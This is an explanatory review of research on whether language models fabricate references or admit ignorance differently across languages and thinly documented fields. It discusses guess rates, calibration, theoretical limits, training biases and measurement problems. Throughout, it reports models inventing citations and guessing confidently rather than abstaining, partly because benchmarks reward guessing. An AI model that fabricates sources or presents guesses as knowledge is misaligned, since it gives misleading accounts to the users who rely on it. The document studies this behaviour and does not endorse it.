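# Whether AI models admit ignorance as readily in every language and field

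## What honesty about an unknown source means and how it is measured

A large language model is a computer program that produces text using statistical patterns learned from a very large body of writing. People use these models, through products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, to look up facts, find published research and check the law. The models know far more about some subjects than others because they have more writing to learn from. The web has much more text in English than in Yoruba, for example, and researchers have published much more on depression than on rarer disorders. When a model doesn't know a fact, it can still produce a sentence that looks factual. Researchers call a model honest when its answers reflect what it does and does not know, without implying anything about its intentions. Whether models are equally honest in every language and field is a separate question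 from whether they know equally much.

Suppose someone asks a model for a journal article on app-based treatment of body dysmorphic disorder, a condition in which people fixate on slight or imagined flaws in their appearance. Few trials of this treatment exist. The model may give a correct reference, with the right authors, title, journal and year for an article that exists. It may cite a real article but get some details wrong, such as the volume number. It may fabricate a reference, either by citing an article that does not exist or by attributing to a real article something it does not contain. Or it may abstain by saying it does not know or declining to name an article.

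It is easy to get a language model to fabricate a source. For *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Llama, without web search, for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. Each model gave a different title and year, all of them wrong.

Fabrication percentages from different studies are not exactly comparable because researchers differ on when a faulty reference counts as fabricated. Walters and Wilder (2023), in *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT*, counted a work as real if they could find a match or near-match on both title and authors, so a wrong journal name was only an error. Linardon, Jarman and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, used nearly the same rule. Ansari (2026), in *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*,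 applied a stricter one to 100 false citations from papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference. One of these citations has the title of a real paper but omits two of its authors, adds a person who did not write it, and gives the wrong conference and year. Ansari counts it as hallucinated, while Walters and Wilder would probably have called it real with errors.

Invented references are hard to spot because each part looks right. *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* (2026) describes real journal names attached to titles those journals never published, author lists made up of surnames common in the field, and titles that nearly paraphrase real ones. A working link is weak evidence that a reference is real. Linardon and colleagues found that 21 of the 33 fabricated references for which GPT-4o supplied a DOI (the permanent identifier of a publication) led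 to real articles on unrelated subjects. The studies reviewed in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) found that even in references to real works, the DOI is the least reliable part and the title the most reliable. *Zero-Cost Detection of Fabricated Citations* (2026) rates as most severe the case where the paper exists and every detail is correct, but the paper does not support the claim. This case is even harder to spot, and a study that checks only whether cited works exist will miss it.

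Legal citations allow a cleaner test because a statute has a fixed list of articles. In *Do LLMs Fabricate Legal Citations?*, Alrajeh (2026) asked models which article of a data-protection law governs a given matter. A model could name the right article, an existing but wrong one, or a number higher than the law's last article, such as Article 57 of a Saudi statute with 43 articles. It could also abstain, and Alrajeh reports abstentions separately as the safe way to fail. Some trap questions asked about provisions that do not exist, and the correct response to those was to abstain.

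### Knowing less and guessing more

*A Survey on the Honesty of Large Language Models* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) splits honesty into two abilities: self-knowledge, which is recognising what the model knows and does not know, and self-expression, which is putting what it knows faithfully into words. A model that fabricates a reference may lack self-knowledge, or it may have some internal sign of its ignorance that it does not express in its answer.

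Both abilities presuppose a knowledge boundary, the line between questions a model can answer correctly and those it cannot. The line is blurry in practice. *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* (2024) distinguishes facts that a model produces for any phrasing of the question from facts that it produces only for some phrasings. A fact that a model produces in English but not in Arabic would belong to the second group, so a wrong answer in one language does not prove that the model lacks the fact.

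To compare honesty across subjects of unequal difficulty, one needs a measure that sets aside what the model gets right. The most widely reported comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, put 6,000 questions to each model and graded every answer as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. When the true figure is 24.8, for instance, "25" is partially correct and 28.0 is incorrect. A reply that professes ignorance and then offers a tentative name counts as not attempted. The guess rate, which the company calls the "hallucination rate", is then:

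guess rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted)

The current version of the test, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, keeps this formula.

A hypothetical model is asked 1,000 questions in each of two languages, and none of its answers are partially correct. It gets 700 right in language A and 300 in language B. The table shows the results if it guesses on half of the questions it cannot answer correctly, and the results if it guesses less often in B.

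| | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Guess rate | Wrong answers as share of attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language A | 700 | 150 | 150 | 50% | 18% |
| Language B, equally cautious | 300 | 350 | 350 | 50% | 54% |
| Language B, more cautious | 300 | 140 | 560 | 20% | 32% |

The model is equally honest in languages A and B, because in both it abstains on half of the questions whose answers it doesn't know. It does more harm in B, where speakers receive 350 wrong answers, compared with 150 in A. If the model guessed on only 20% of these questions in B, the wrong answers there would fall to 140, slightly fewer than in A, but it would leave 560 questions unanswered.

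The last column matters because some researchers use that measure under the same name. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) defines its hallucination rate as the share of wrong answers among attempted ones. By that measure the model looks worse in B than in A even when it is much more cautious in B, because the rate reflects both how much the model doesn't know and how readily it guesses. A report that "hallucination" is higher in some language is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the denominator.

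Models that know about the same amount can differ in how often they guess. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% incorrectly, and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% incorrectly, and abstained on 52%. Of the questions it didn't answer correctly, o4-mini therefore guessed on about 99%, and gpt-5-thinking-mini on about 33%.

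The guess rate also has weaknesses. A model that abstains on every question scores a perfect 0%, so accuracy should be reported alongside it. Lucky guesses count as knowledge, which is a small problem for questions about names and dates but a larger one for true-or-false questions. The questions a model doesn't know also differ between languages. The 300 it misses in language A may be the truly obscure ones, while the 700 it misses in language B include many that would be easy in another language. If the model abstains more readily on questions that look obscure, it could have the same guess rate in both languages even though it is less honest in one of them.

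### Confidence

A guess rate records only whether a model answered. Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. When a well-calibrated model gives answers with 80% confidence, about 80% of them are correct. Researchers measure confidence by asking the model for a percentage, reading the probability it assigned to its own words, or sampling several answers and checking how well they agree.

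The usual summary is the expected calibration error, or ECE. As Li and colleagues set it out, one divides the confidence scale into equal intervals, sorts the answers into them, and compares average confidence with accuracy in each group:

ECE = sum over all groups of (answers in group / all answers) × |accuracy − average confidence|

Lower is better, and zero is perfect. Here is the calculation for 100 imaginary answers in three groups:

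| Average confidence | Answers | Correct | Accuracy | Gap | Gap × share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 50 | 40 | 80% | 0.15 | 0.075 |
| 75% | 30 | 18 | 60% | 0.15 | 0.045 |
| 35% | 20 | 9 | 45% | 0.10 | 0.020 |
| All answers | 100 | 67 | 67% | | ECE = 0.140 |

The model is overconfident in the top two groups, where it is right less often than its confidence implies, and underconfident in the group at 35%. The formula discards this direction because it takes the absolute size of each gap, but the direction matters a good deal to users. An overconfident model presents false references with assurance in a thinly documented field, while an underconfident model withholds or hedges correct answers.

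A model can also have a low ECE when its confidence scores are uninformative. If it gets 300 of 1,000 questions right and gives every answer 30% confidence, its ECE is zero, but nobody can tell from the scores which 300 answers to trust. Researchers therefore also measure how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, often using AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. ECE also depends on the number and width of the groups. In a small test set, some groups hold so few answers that chance alone produces a gap between confidence and accuracy, so ECE is less reliable for languages with few test questions.

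### Errors about the world and errors about a document

A factual error is a false statement about the world, while a faithfulness error is a statement that departs from a document the model was given. Bang and colleagues illustrate the difference with a document that falsely places the 2024 Olympics on Mars. If a model is asked where the games took place according to the document and answers "Paris", it is factually right but unfaithful. They add a third standard, consistency with the training data. If a model whose training ended in September 2023 names Tokyo as the latest Summer Olympics host, they do not count this as hallucination, because the answer matches what the model learned. Similarly, after a legislature amends a statute, a model may cite the old text, which is no longer correct but was not invented.

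Closed-book tests give a model no documents or search tools, so it can use only what it learned in training. Jackson and colleagues test this way, and all their questions are in English. Tests with documents or search measure how well a model finds and reads material. Results from one kind of test do not carry over to the other, since a model may summarise a Swahili article faithfully and still invent a reference when it has no article to read.

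### How researchers measure scarcity

A low-resource language is one with little text available for training. Researchers usually judge this by the language's share of large web crawls or by the size of its Wikipedia. Both are proxies, since outsiders can seldom inspect the training text itself.

A thinly documented field is a subject, place or body of law on which little has been written, so each fact appears rarely in the training data. Some researchers measure this by counting publications or trials. Linardon and colleagues note more than 100 clinical trials of digital treatment for depression, roughly a dozen for binge eating disorder and fewer for body dysmorphic disorder. Others count how often a paper has been cited. Bang and colleagues sort Wikipedia pages into ten groups by harmonic centrality, a score that is higher for pages that many others can reach through few links. The most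 direct measure is the share of items that occur exactly once in the training data, which requires access to that data. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026) takes this measure from the statistics of unseen events.

Languages with little written text and subjects with little coverage often go together, because people write about local law, history and medicine mainly in the local language. But someone can ask in Yoruba about the football World Cup, or in English about a village that only two books mention. Alrajeh varies the query language (the language in which a question is asked) independently of the subject, by putting every question in both Arabic and English and asking about both the European Union's data-protection regulation and the Saudi data-protection law.

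### How the prompt changes abstention

A model's "I don't know" may partly reflect the wording of the test, although each measure of abstention assumes that it reflects what the model knows. In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025, revised 2026), Ling, Liu and colleagues gave three commercial models true-or-false logic problems, first with only those two choices and then with "Unknown" added. Every problem had a definite answer, but with the third choice available, accuracy fell by 19.8 percentage points on average and the models chose "Unknown" 34.5% of the time. An irrelevant word such as "Cerulean" in place of "Unknown" had nearly the same effect.

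When the researchers removed the option to decline and posed the declined problems again, the models got about 66% right. Ling and colleagues conclude that the models could have answered. That is true of some problems, but a model that could solve only a third of them and guessed at the rest would also score about 66%, since random guessing is right half the time. Much of the abstention may therefore have been warranted. The effect was small on multiple-choice questions and weaker in larger models. The affected problems test deduction, so it is still unknown how large the effect is for forgotten facts or missing references.

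Prompts can also push models towards fabrication. Linardon and colleagues asked for at least 20 citations per review, and Walters and Wilder asked for at least five. These minimums leave a model little room to abstain, and neither study counts abstentions, so their figures give a fabrication rate but no guess rate. The models still showed occasional restraint. One of GPT-4o's six reviews stopped at 17 citations, and one bibliography from the older GPT-3.5 came with a note that its entries were samples, not actual sources.

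A fair comparison between languages has to give the model the same option to say it doesn't know in each one. Alrajeh includes an explicit "unsure" option in every prompt, written in the language of the question. If testers offered this option in English but not in Arabic, they could find a difference in honesty that their own prompts had caused.

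## Four explanations of why honesty might vary

If a fair test still finds that a model fabricates more in Yoruba than in English, or more about a rare disorder than about depression, there are four main explanations. The model may have seen too little text on the subject to learn the facts. Its developers may have trained it to recognise and admit ignorance mainly in English. They may have rewarded guessing in every language, so that false answers are most common where the model knows least. Or the researchers' methods may have created part of the difference. Several of these can be true at once, but they have different implications for whether the model is less honest in Yoruba or only less knowledgeable, and for what would help.

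### Scarcity

A model can work out some facts from rules. It can tell that 572 is less than 120,523 without having seen the two numbers together. It has to memorise arbitrary facts, such as a stranger's birthday, and it gets few chances to do so when they are rare. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2025) traces this idea to the computer scientist Vitaly Feldman, who proved that memorisation is unavoidable for examples in the "long tail", the many cases that each occur rarely. Feldman's measure compares how often a model gets an example right when its training data include that example and when they don't. If a fact appears in only one example, a model trained without that example has no basis for getting the fact right.

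In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) proved a lower limit on how often a model invents arbitrary facts. Their theorem concerns pretraining, the first stage of building a model, in which it learns to predict a large collection of text. They assume ideal conditions, in which every training document is true, contains at most one arbitrary statement, and comes at random from an unchanging source. After training, the model generates statements without being asked a question.

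Even a large sample misses some true statements. Kalai and Vempala use a method that goes back to Alan Turing to estimate how much is missing. The chance that the next statement from the source is new roughly equals the share of sampled statements that occur exactly once. If 40 of a birdwatcher's first 100 sightings are of species seen only once, the next sighting has about a 40% chance of being a new species.

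The theorem also uses "calibration" in a special sense, which concerns the text a model generates and not its confidence in an answer. A model is calibrated in this sense if the statements it generates with a given probability have, on average, that same probability in the source. Such a model gives unseen statements, as a group, at least about as much probability as the source does. But it cannot distinguish the true unseen statements from the false ones, which vastly outnumber them, so nearly all of that probability goes to falsehoods.

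The simplest exact version holds with probability at least 1 − δ, where one can choose any δ between 0 and 1:

rate of false statements ≥ M − C − 3e^(−s)/δ − √(6 ln(6/δ) / n)

Here n is the number of training documents, and M is the number of facts that appear exactly once in them, divided by n. C is the model's miscalibration, and s measures how rare true statements are, with at least e^s false statements for every true one. The theorem also assumes that, given the training data, all unseen statements are equally likely to be true and have the same expected frequency.

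In a richly documented field, 5% of training statements might occur only once, compared with 40% in a sparse one. For simplicity, each field is treated here as a separate collection of text, with a perfectly calibrated model (C = 0) and a million false statements for every true one. Setting δ to 0.01 makes the limit hold with 99% probability.

| | Rich field | Sparse field |
|---|---|---|
| Training statements (n) | 1,000,000 | 10,000 |
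| Facts seen exactly once | 50,000 | 4,000 |
| M | 5% | 40% |
| Correction for the rarity of truth | 0.03 points | 0.03 points |
| Correction for sample size | 0.6 points | 6.2 points |
| Minimum rate of false statements | 4.4% | 33.8% |

A miscalibration of 10 percentage points would lower the minimum in the sparse field to 23.8% and eliminate it in the rich field. M is a share of training statements, not of distinct facts. For example, the sparse field might contain 4,000 facts stated once and 600 stated ten times each, so 87% of its distinct facts would be stated only once.

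The limit can't be raised much in general, because a nearly calibrated algorithm described by Kalai and Vempala makes false statements at a rate of at most M. The algorithm usually repeats memorised facts and otherwise picks an unseen statement at random. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (Miao and Kearns, 2025) reports simulations in which false statements rose roughly in line with M.

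Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, drop the assumption about expected frequencies and consider only how much probability a model gives to statements outside its training data, which they call innovation. They prove that innovation leads to false statements with high probability, whether or not the model is calibrated. More training data cannot eliminate these falsehoods, because in this framework a model is certain to avoid them only if it repeats its training data.

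The theorem does not apply to assistants such as ChatGPT, which developers train further after pretraining and which can decline to answer. Kalai and Vempala write that this further training, called post-training, reduces falsehoods but makes models less calibrated. OpenAI writes in its summary for general readers that hallucinations are not inevitable, because models can abstain when uncertain. For example, a program that answers from a fixed database and says "I don't know" to everything else would never hallucinate.

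*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* extends the theorem to models that answer questions and whose training text includes abstentions. If 20% of birthday facts appear once in that text, a pretrained model should invent at least about 20% of the birthdays it gives. Adding examples of "I don't know" to the training text does not solve this, probably because they reflect what their writers didn't know rather than what the model doesn't know. This version needs far more data to be informative because its correction for sample size is (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, where N is the number of training examples. For 10,000 examples the correction is about 90 percentage points, so this version would give no minimum for the sparse field in the table.

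Scarcity explains invented references less well than invented birthdays. Kalai and Vempala point out that even an uncited article usually appears on its authors' CVs, on institutional web pages and in several indexes, so few references should occur only once. They suggest that models may instead lack the capacity to store so many titles reliably. For scarcity to explain fabricated references in thinly documented fields, models must also remember facts poorly after seeing them three or four times, which is plausible but does not follow from the theorem.

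If scarcity is the main cause, fabrication should increase as coverage of a subject falls, even when all the questions are in English. The language of the question should matter much less. Under the theorem, every statement of a fact counts, whatever its wording, so a fact stated a thousand times in English and once in Yoruba does not count as appearing only once. Scarcity would produce errors about famous subjects in Yoruba only if the model stored facts separately by language or failed to connect the Yoruba question with what it had learned in English.

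Scarcity also does not imply less honesty. The theorem limits the share of a model's statements that are false, and that share can rise while the guess rate stays the same, as it did for the equally cautious model in languages A and B.

### English-centred training

A model might know a fact and still misjudge how sure it should be when the question comes in another language. *Beyond the Final Layer* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) makes the most developed case for this view. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and the last layer sets the probability of each possible next word. Researchers usually read the model's confidence from these probabilities. Zhou and colleagues argue that training dominated by English has made the final layer a poor guide to confidence in other languages.

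Zhou and colleagues support this by reading out the model's confidence at each layer. In English, confidence matches accuracy more closely in deeper layers, and most closely in the last. In most other languages, the match is closest some layers earlier and then gets worse. Previous researchers found that representations of meaning are most similar across languages in roughly those earlier layers. Alignment, the part of post-training that shapes how a model responds, acts most directly on the output, and the gap between languages is largest in the models with the most English-centred alignment. They conclude that their findings are consistent with the last layer specialising in English, which makes confidence match accuracy less well in other languages.

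This would be a failure of self-expression, in the terms of the previous section. The model would have a usable sign of its ignorance in its inner layers, but that sign would be distorted before it reached the answer. If so, developers could improve honesty in Yoruba without teaching the model any new facts about Nigeria.

Zhou and colleagues also explain why developers might have overlooked the problem. They borrow the term "Square One Bias" for researchers' tendency to improve models in one respect at a time. Some improve alignment in English and others extend models to more languages, but few work on both.

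All this concerns confidence, which Zhou and colleagues measure mainly with multiple-choice questions. An assistant must also learn to say "I don't know." During post-training, people or other models show it which questions to decline and how. If most of those examples are in English, the assistant may learn to link abstaining with English phrases and question types. It could then have a good sense of what it doesn't know in Swahili and still answer, because it has seldom seen a Swahili question answered with "I don't know." This is a reasonable guess about why abstention fails to carry over to other languages, but evidence about confidence cannot establish it.

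The explanation also leaves open whether poorly transferred confidence would be too high or too low. Zhou and colleagues find both, depending on the model, but only overconfidence would lead to more fabrication in Swahili.

The clearest sign of English-centred training would be a difference in honesty between languages on famous subjects. If a model can name the capital of France in every language but its confidence is much less reliable in some of them, scarcity of facts is not the reason. On obscure subjects, English-centred training and scarcity of facts are hard to separate, because languages with little text for pretraining usually have few examples for post-training as well. A simple correlation between honesty and the amount of text in a language therefore supports both explanations.

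### Incentives

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing is always the better strategy. A guess at a stranger's birthday has about a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point, while "I don't know" has no chance.

Researchers at OpenAI and Georgia Tech compare two imaginary models that know the same things. Model A says when it is unsure and never fabricates, while Model B always guesses. Model B scores higher on tests that give no credit for abstaining. The researchers reviewed ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no such credit and the tenth, WildBench, gave only partial credit. Developers use such scores to choose training data, architectures and algorithms, so they end up selecting models that guess, even if they would prefer honest ones. A few specialised tests that penalise fabrication cannot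 offset this while most of the prominent benchmarks favour guessing.

The remedy in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* is to penalise wrong answers and to state the penalty in the question. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, for some t of at least 0 and less than 1. A model whose answer has probability c of being right can then expect

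expected score = c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t)

Answering pays when this is greater than zero. Multiplying by 1 − t, which is positive, gives

c(1 − t) − (1 − c)t > 0

c − ct − t + ct > 0

c > t

So the model should answer only when its confidence exceeds t. For t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points:

| Confidence | Expected score if it answers | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.60 − 0.40 × 3 = −0.60 | Abstain |
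| 75% | 0.75 − 0.25 × 3 = 0 | Either |
| 80% | 0.80 − 0.20 × 3 = +0.20 | Answer |

The paper's 2025 preprint misprints this penalty as 2, which would put the threshold at two-thirds. Setting t to zero removes the penalty and restores ordinary scoring, under which any guess is worth making. Testers can create the same incentive as a threshold of 0.75 without negative marks by giving 0.75 points for abstaining and none for a wrong answer.

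Unless a model is told the penalty for a wrong answer, it cannot distinguish an exam that rewards guessing from a request for advice on a lift's load limit. Stating the penalty helps only if the model can estimate how likely its answers are to be correct. Four leading models abstained more as the stated confidence threshold rose, but at penalties of 3 and 9 points all four would have scored higher by abstaining on every question.

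This argument applies equally to every language and subject. If tests alone determined behaviour, a model would guess whenever it was unsure, in English as much as in Yoruba. It would still give more false answers in Yoruba, because it would be unsure more often. Incentives can therefore explain why fabrication is widespread and, together with scarcity, why it is more common in some languages and subjects. But they can't explain why a model would guess on a larger share of the questions it can't answer in one language than in another.

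Honesty might vary between languages if the incentives differ between them. If developers began to penalise wrong answers only in English tests, models might learn to abstain in English and keep guessing in other languages. The gap would come partly from the incentive and partly from English-centred training, and the remedy would be to apply the penalties in every language.

### Measurement

Falsehoods are hard to count fairly across thirty languages. Researchers who study long answers often use a detector, a model trained to mark false passages. If the detector is less accurate in one language, models can appear more or less honest in that language than they are.

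Suppose that in each of two languages, 10% of the words a model writes are in false passages, and the detector finds 80% of those words. In the first language, 80% of the words it marks are in false passages, so it marks 10% of all words. In the second, only half are, so it marks 16%. A researcher who treated these figures as the true rates would report 60% more hallucination in the second language. Correcting the error requires knowing how accurate the detector is in each language.

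Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025) made such corrections for 30 languages in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate across Languages?*, and their work shows how difficult this is. They hired people to mark false passages in Arabic, Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish. Against these human labels, their main detector's F1 score, which combines the share of false words it finds with the share of its marks that are right, ranged from 58.7 in Chinese to 72.5 in Turkish. For the other 25 languages, they relied on answers in which GPT-4 had deliberately inserted falsehoods. Such planted errors are easier to detect. In German, the same detector scored 89.5 on planted errors and 65.0 on the human labels. Both kinds of label led to similar estimates of hallucination in the five languages that had both, but all five have plenty of text, so this is only weak evidence that planted errors give reliable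 estimates for languages with little text.

Answer length can also mislead. Suppose 5% of a model's claims are false in every language, independently of one another. An English answer with 20 claims has a 64% chance of containing at least one falsehood, while a Swahili answer with 8 claims has a 34% chance. The model looks nearly twice as bad in English when falsehoods are counted by answer, even though its error rate per claim is the same in both languages. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues report that longer answers raise the raw counts in languages with more text. Length can therefore hide or exaggerate a disadvantage for low-resource languages.

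The questions may also differ in difficulty between languages. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues had a language model write their questions using Wikipedia articles as references. If a small Wikipedia covers mostly famous subjects, questions based on it will be easier than questions based on the English one. If it has many articles on local villages and politicians, the questions may be harder. Translating one set of questions into every language avoids this problem, but the translations may contain errors and the subjects may interest mainly English speakers.

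If this explanation is right, the gap should shrink when researchers correct for detector error, answer length and choice of questions. It should also be smaller in tests that need no detector, such as Alrajeh's questions about data-protection laws. Answer length does not affect the results of that test either, so a large gap there would have to come from the wording of the questions or from the model itself.

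### What each explanation predicts

Three cases help to separate the explanations. With a rare topic in English, the language stays the same but the model knows less about the subject. With a famous topic in a low-resource language, facts are plentiful but the model has seen little text in that language. Retraining a model to abstain changes its behaviour without giving it new facts. The predictions below assume that each explanation acts alone, and a mixture of causes would make them less distinct.

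| Explanation | Rare topic asked in English | Famous topic asked in a low-resource language | Model retrained to abstain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarcity | Many fabrications, because the model has seldom seen the facts | Few fabrications, provided the model can use facts it learned in other languages | Fewer fabrications everywhere, but many more abstentions on rare topics |
| English-centred training | Ignorance admitted about as readily as on other English questions | Unreliable confidence, leading to fabrications or needless abstentions | After retraining in English only, the gap between languages persists or widens; after retraining in many languages, it narrows |
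| Incentives | Guessing whenever the model is unsure | Guessing as readily as in English, but few false answers if the model knows the facts | Lower guess rates in every language and field where wrong answers carry a penalty |
| Measurement | No effect of language, though the choice of questions still matters | A reported gap that shrinks after correction for detectors, answer length and questions | Lower raw counts, partly because abstentions are short and contain no claims to mark as false |

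## Do models invent more references in thinly documented fields?

In most controlled comparisons, models fabricate a larger share of their references where the literature is thin. The best controlled comparison, by Linardon and colleagues, stays within one discipline and varies only the disorder and the breadth of the question. In June 2025 they had GPT-4o write six literature reviews, each in a new session. Three were general overviews of a disorder and three covered its digital treatments. The researchers then looked for every reference in Google Scholar, other databases and, as a last resort, the journal issue where it should have appeared.

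| Fabricated references | General overview | Digital treatments | Both reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major depression | 1 of 35 (3%) | 3 of 33 (9%) | 4 of 68 (6%) |
| Binge eating disorder | 6 of 36 (17%) | 11 of 24 (46%) | 17 of 60 (28%) |
| Body dysmorphic disorder | 10 of 31 (32%) | 4 of 17 (24%) | 14 of 48 (29%) |

GPT-4o's fabrication rate differed greatly between depression and the other two disorders, but it did not otherwise consistently follow the size of the literature. Body dysmorphic disorder has the smallest literature of the three, yet GPT-4o fabricated references about as often for binge eating disorder. Narrowing the question to digital treatments should also leave fewer papers to cite, but while the fabrication rate then rose for depression and binge eating disorder, it fell for body dysmorphic disorder.

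Accuracy in the details is more closely related to the size of the literature. Of GPT-4o's references, 41 of 68 for depression were real and free of errors (60%), compared with 26 of 60 for binge eating disorder (43%) and 10 of 48 for body dysmorphic disorder (21%).

The experiment's main weakness is that each cell of the table represents a single review. References from one session are not independent, but the statistical test assumes that all 176 are. One review, on digital treatments for binge eating disorder, contained 11 of the 35 fabricated references, and a second run of the same prompt might have produced more or fewer.

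Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, used far more data. Ten models from seven developers answered identical prompts in four fields and gave 69,557 references, which Naser checked automatically against three databases. The share that failed the check was 27% in language processing and AI, 39% in biomedicine, 42% in climate and environmental science, and 50% in structural engineering. Naser did not measure how much literature each field has, but points out that AI researchers post much of their work on open sites, while structural engineers publish mainly in subscription journals.

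Many of these failures are probably real papers with garbled details. Naser scored each reference from 0 to 100, mostly on how closely its title matched a known one, and counted any score below 80 as a failure. Of the failures, 58% scored between 65 and 79. When Naser had another model search the web for 75 of these, 71 turned out to be real. Lowering the threshold to 65 cuts the overall failure rate from 42% to 17%. The gap between fields could shrink too, because it may partly reflect how well the databases cover each field. Naser chose Semantic Scholar partly for its coverage of computer science and biomedicine, but chose no database specifically for engineering.

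*GhostCite* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models by asking for references in 40 research domains, and reported overall fabrication rates from 14% for DeepSeek to 95% for Tencent's Hunyuan. Averaged across models, the rates by domain ranged from 29% for computation and language to 80% for digital libraries. DeepSeek fabricated 2.6% of its references in computer vision but 52.5% in a catch-all category called "Other Computer Science". All 40 domains are branches of computer science, so the benchmark doesn't measure fabrication in fields such as history or medicine.

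The amount of literature in a field predicts these rates only loosely. Artificial intelligence, one of the most written-about subjects in computing, had a rate of 57%, compared with 35% for mathematical software and 32% for computational complexity. The prompt, which named a representative paper for each domain, caused part of the high rate in artificial intelligence. Grok 4 mostly combined pieces of the example papers there, so none of its references were real. Without Grok 4, the average for artificial intelligence would still be above 50%.

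### Famous and obscure papers

Every field has some famous papers, so a paper's field is a crude measure of how thinly it is documented. Niimi (2025), in *Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation*, therefore looked at individual papers, using each paper's citation count as a proxy for how often its details appear in training text. GPT-4.1 recommended five papers on each of 20 computer science topics. Of the 100 references, 15 were fully correct, 68 matched a real paper but contained errors, and 17 matched no real paper.

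For the real papers, Niimi compared the generated reference with the true one using cosine similarity, a score computed from numerical representations of the two texts, with 1 for a near-perfect match. Similarity rose with the logarithm of the citation count, with a correlation of 0.75. An extended version, Niimi (2025), in *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, gives the fitted line:

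similarity ≈ 0.129 + 0.088 × ln(citations)

Each tenfold increase in citations therefore adds about 0.20:

| Citations | Predicted similarity |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.33 |
| 100 | 0.53 |
| 1,000 | 0.74 |
| 10,000 | 0.94 |

A reference with a similarity score of 0.8 is still poor. One that scored 0.798 had the right title and first author, but GPT-4.1 had made up the co-authors, journal, volume and pages.

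This correlation leaves out the 17 fabricated references, since a paper that does not exist has no citations. It shows that GPT-4.1 garbles obscure papers more than famous ones, which is not quite the same as fabricating more. Niimi's other test includes the fabrications and splits all 100 references at the median of 818 citations. On a scale from 0 to 2, the mean accuracy score is 1.245 in the upper half and 0.725 in the lower half. But fabricated references score 0 by definition and presumably fell in the lower half because they had no citations. If all 17 did, the mean for the real papers in the lower half is 1.09, and most of the difference disappears.

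The citation counts help with the problem Kalai and Vempala raised, that even an obscure paper appears in several places online. Niimi's results suggest that a model needs far more appearances than that to recall a paper reliably. The fitted curve for GPT-4.1 turns upward at around 90 citations, and near-verbatim recall begins at around 1,200. GPT-4.1 needs the fewest citations to recall titles and first authors, needs many more to get the journal and page numbers right, and is unreliable on the year at every citation count. *Where Fake Citations Are Made* (2026) found that full author lists were the least accurate detail for every model.

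Models also tend to name famous papers. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) summarises a study of 274,000 references that GPT-4o generated for 10,000 papers in many disciplines. Between 40% and 50% of the references existed, and about 90% of those were among the most-cited tenth of papers in their field. Naser found the same pattern. The typical confirmed reference had between about 360 and 1,130 citations, depending on the model, while the typical paper in those fields had 50 to 100.

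This preference suggests how a thin literature could lead to fabrication. Suppose a model can reliably recall 200 papers on depression and 14 on body dysmorphic disorder, and a user asks for 20 on each. The model can fill the first list from memory, but if it must also supply 20 papers for the second, it fabricates six of them, or 30%. If the user had asked for ten on each, it would have fabricated none. If this is right, the fabrication rate depends as much on the length of the list as on the field. Xu and colleagues varied the length between 10 and 30 and found no consistent effect, which counts against the simplest version of this explanation, though some of their models may have run out of papers they could recall well before the tenth reference.

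Recent papers are also thinly documented, since few people have written about them yet. All ten of Naser's models fabricated more when asked for "recent and influential" references than for "seminal and foundational" ones. Naser reports rates of 74% and 55%, but both are higher than the overall rate of 42%, so they cannot describe the whole data set. The direction of the difference is therefore more trustworthy than its size. Xu and colleagues found that 28% of the references their models dated to 2000 were fabricated, compared with 99% of those dated to 2025. Some of the models had finished training before most 2025 papers appeared.

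### Statutes and court cases

In law, researchers can get around the models' preference for famous works by choosing the cases themselves. In *Large Legal Fictions*, Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024) drew 5,000 cases from each of the three levels of the US federal courts: the district courts, where trials take place, the courts of appeals, and the Supreme Court. They asked four models questions about each case, such as who wrote the opinion or whether the court affirmed the lower court's decision. The models are long out of date, but the study's design is still one of the best available.

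On questions with a checkable answer, GPT-4 was wrong 58% of the time and Llama 2 was wrong 88% of the time. Errors were more common for lower courts, less prominent jurisdictions and less prominent cases, as we would expect if models make more errors where documentation is scarce. The comparison between courts is not entirely fair, though. A model asked which court decided a case can tell the court's level from the citation in the question, which leaves one possible answer for the Supreme Court, 13 for the courts of appeals and 94 for the district courts.

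The models were also poor at recognising made-up cases. When Dahl and colleagues asked whether a case was real, the models tended to answer "yes" either way, which partly explains why they did well on real cases.

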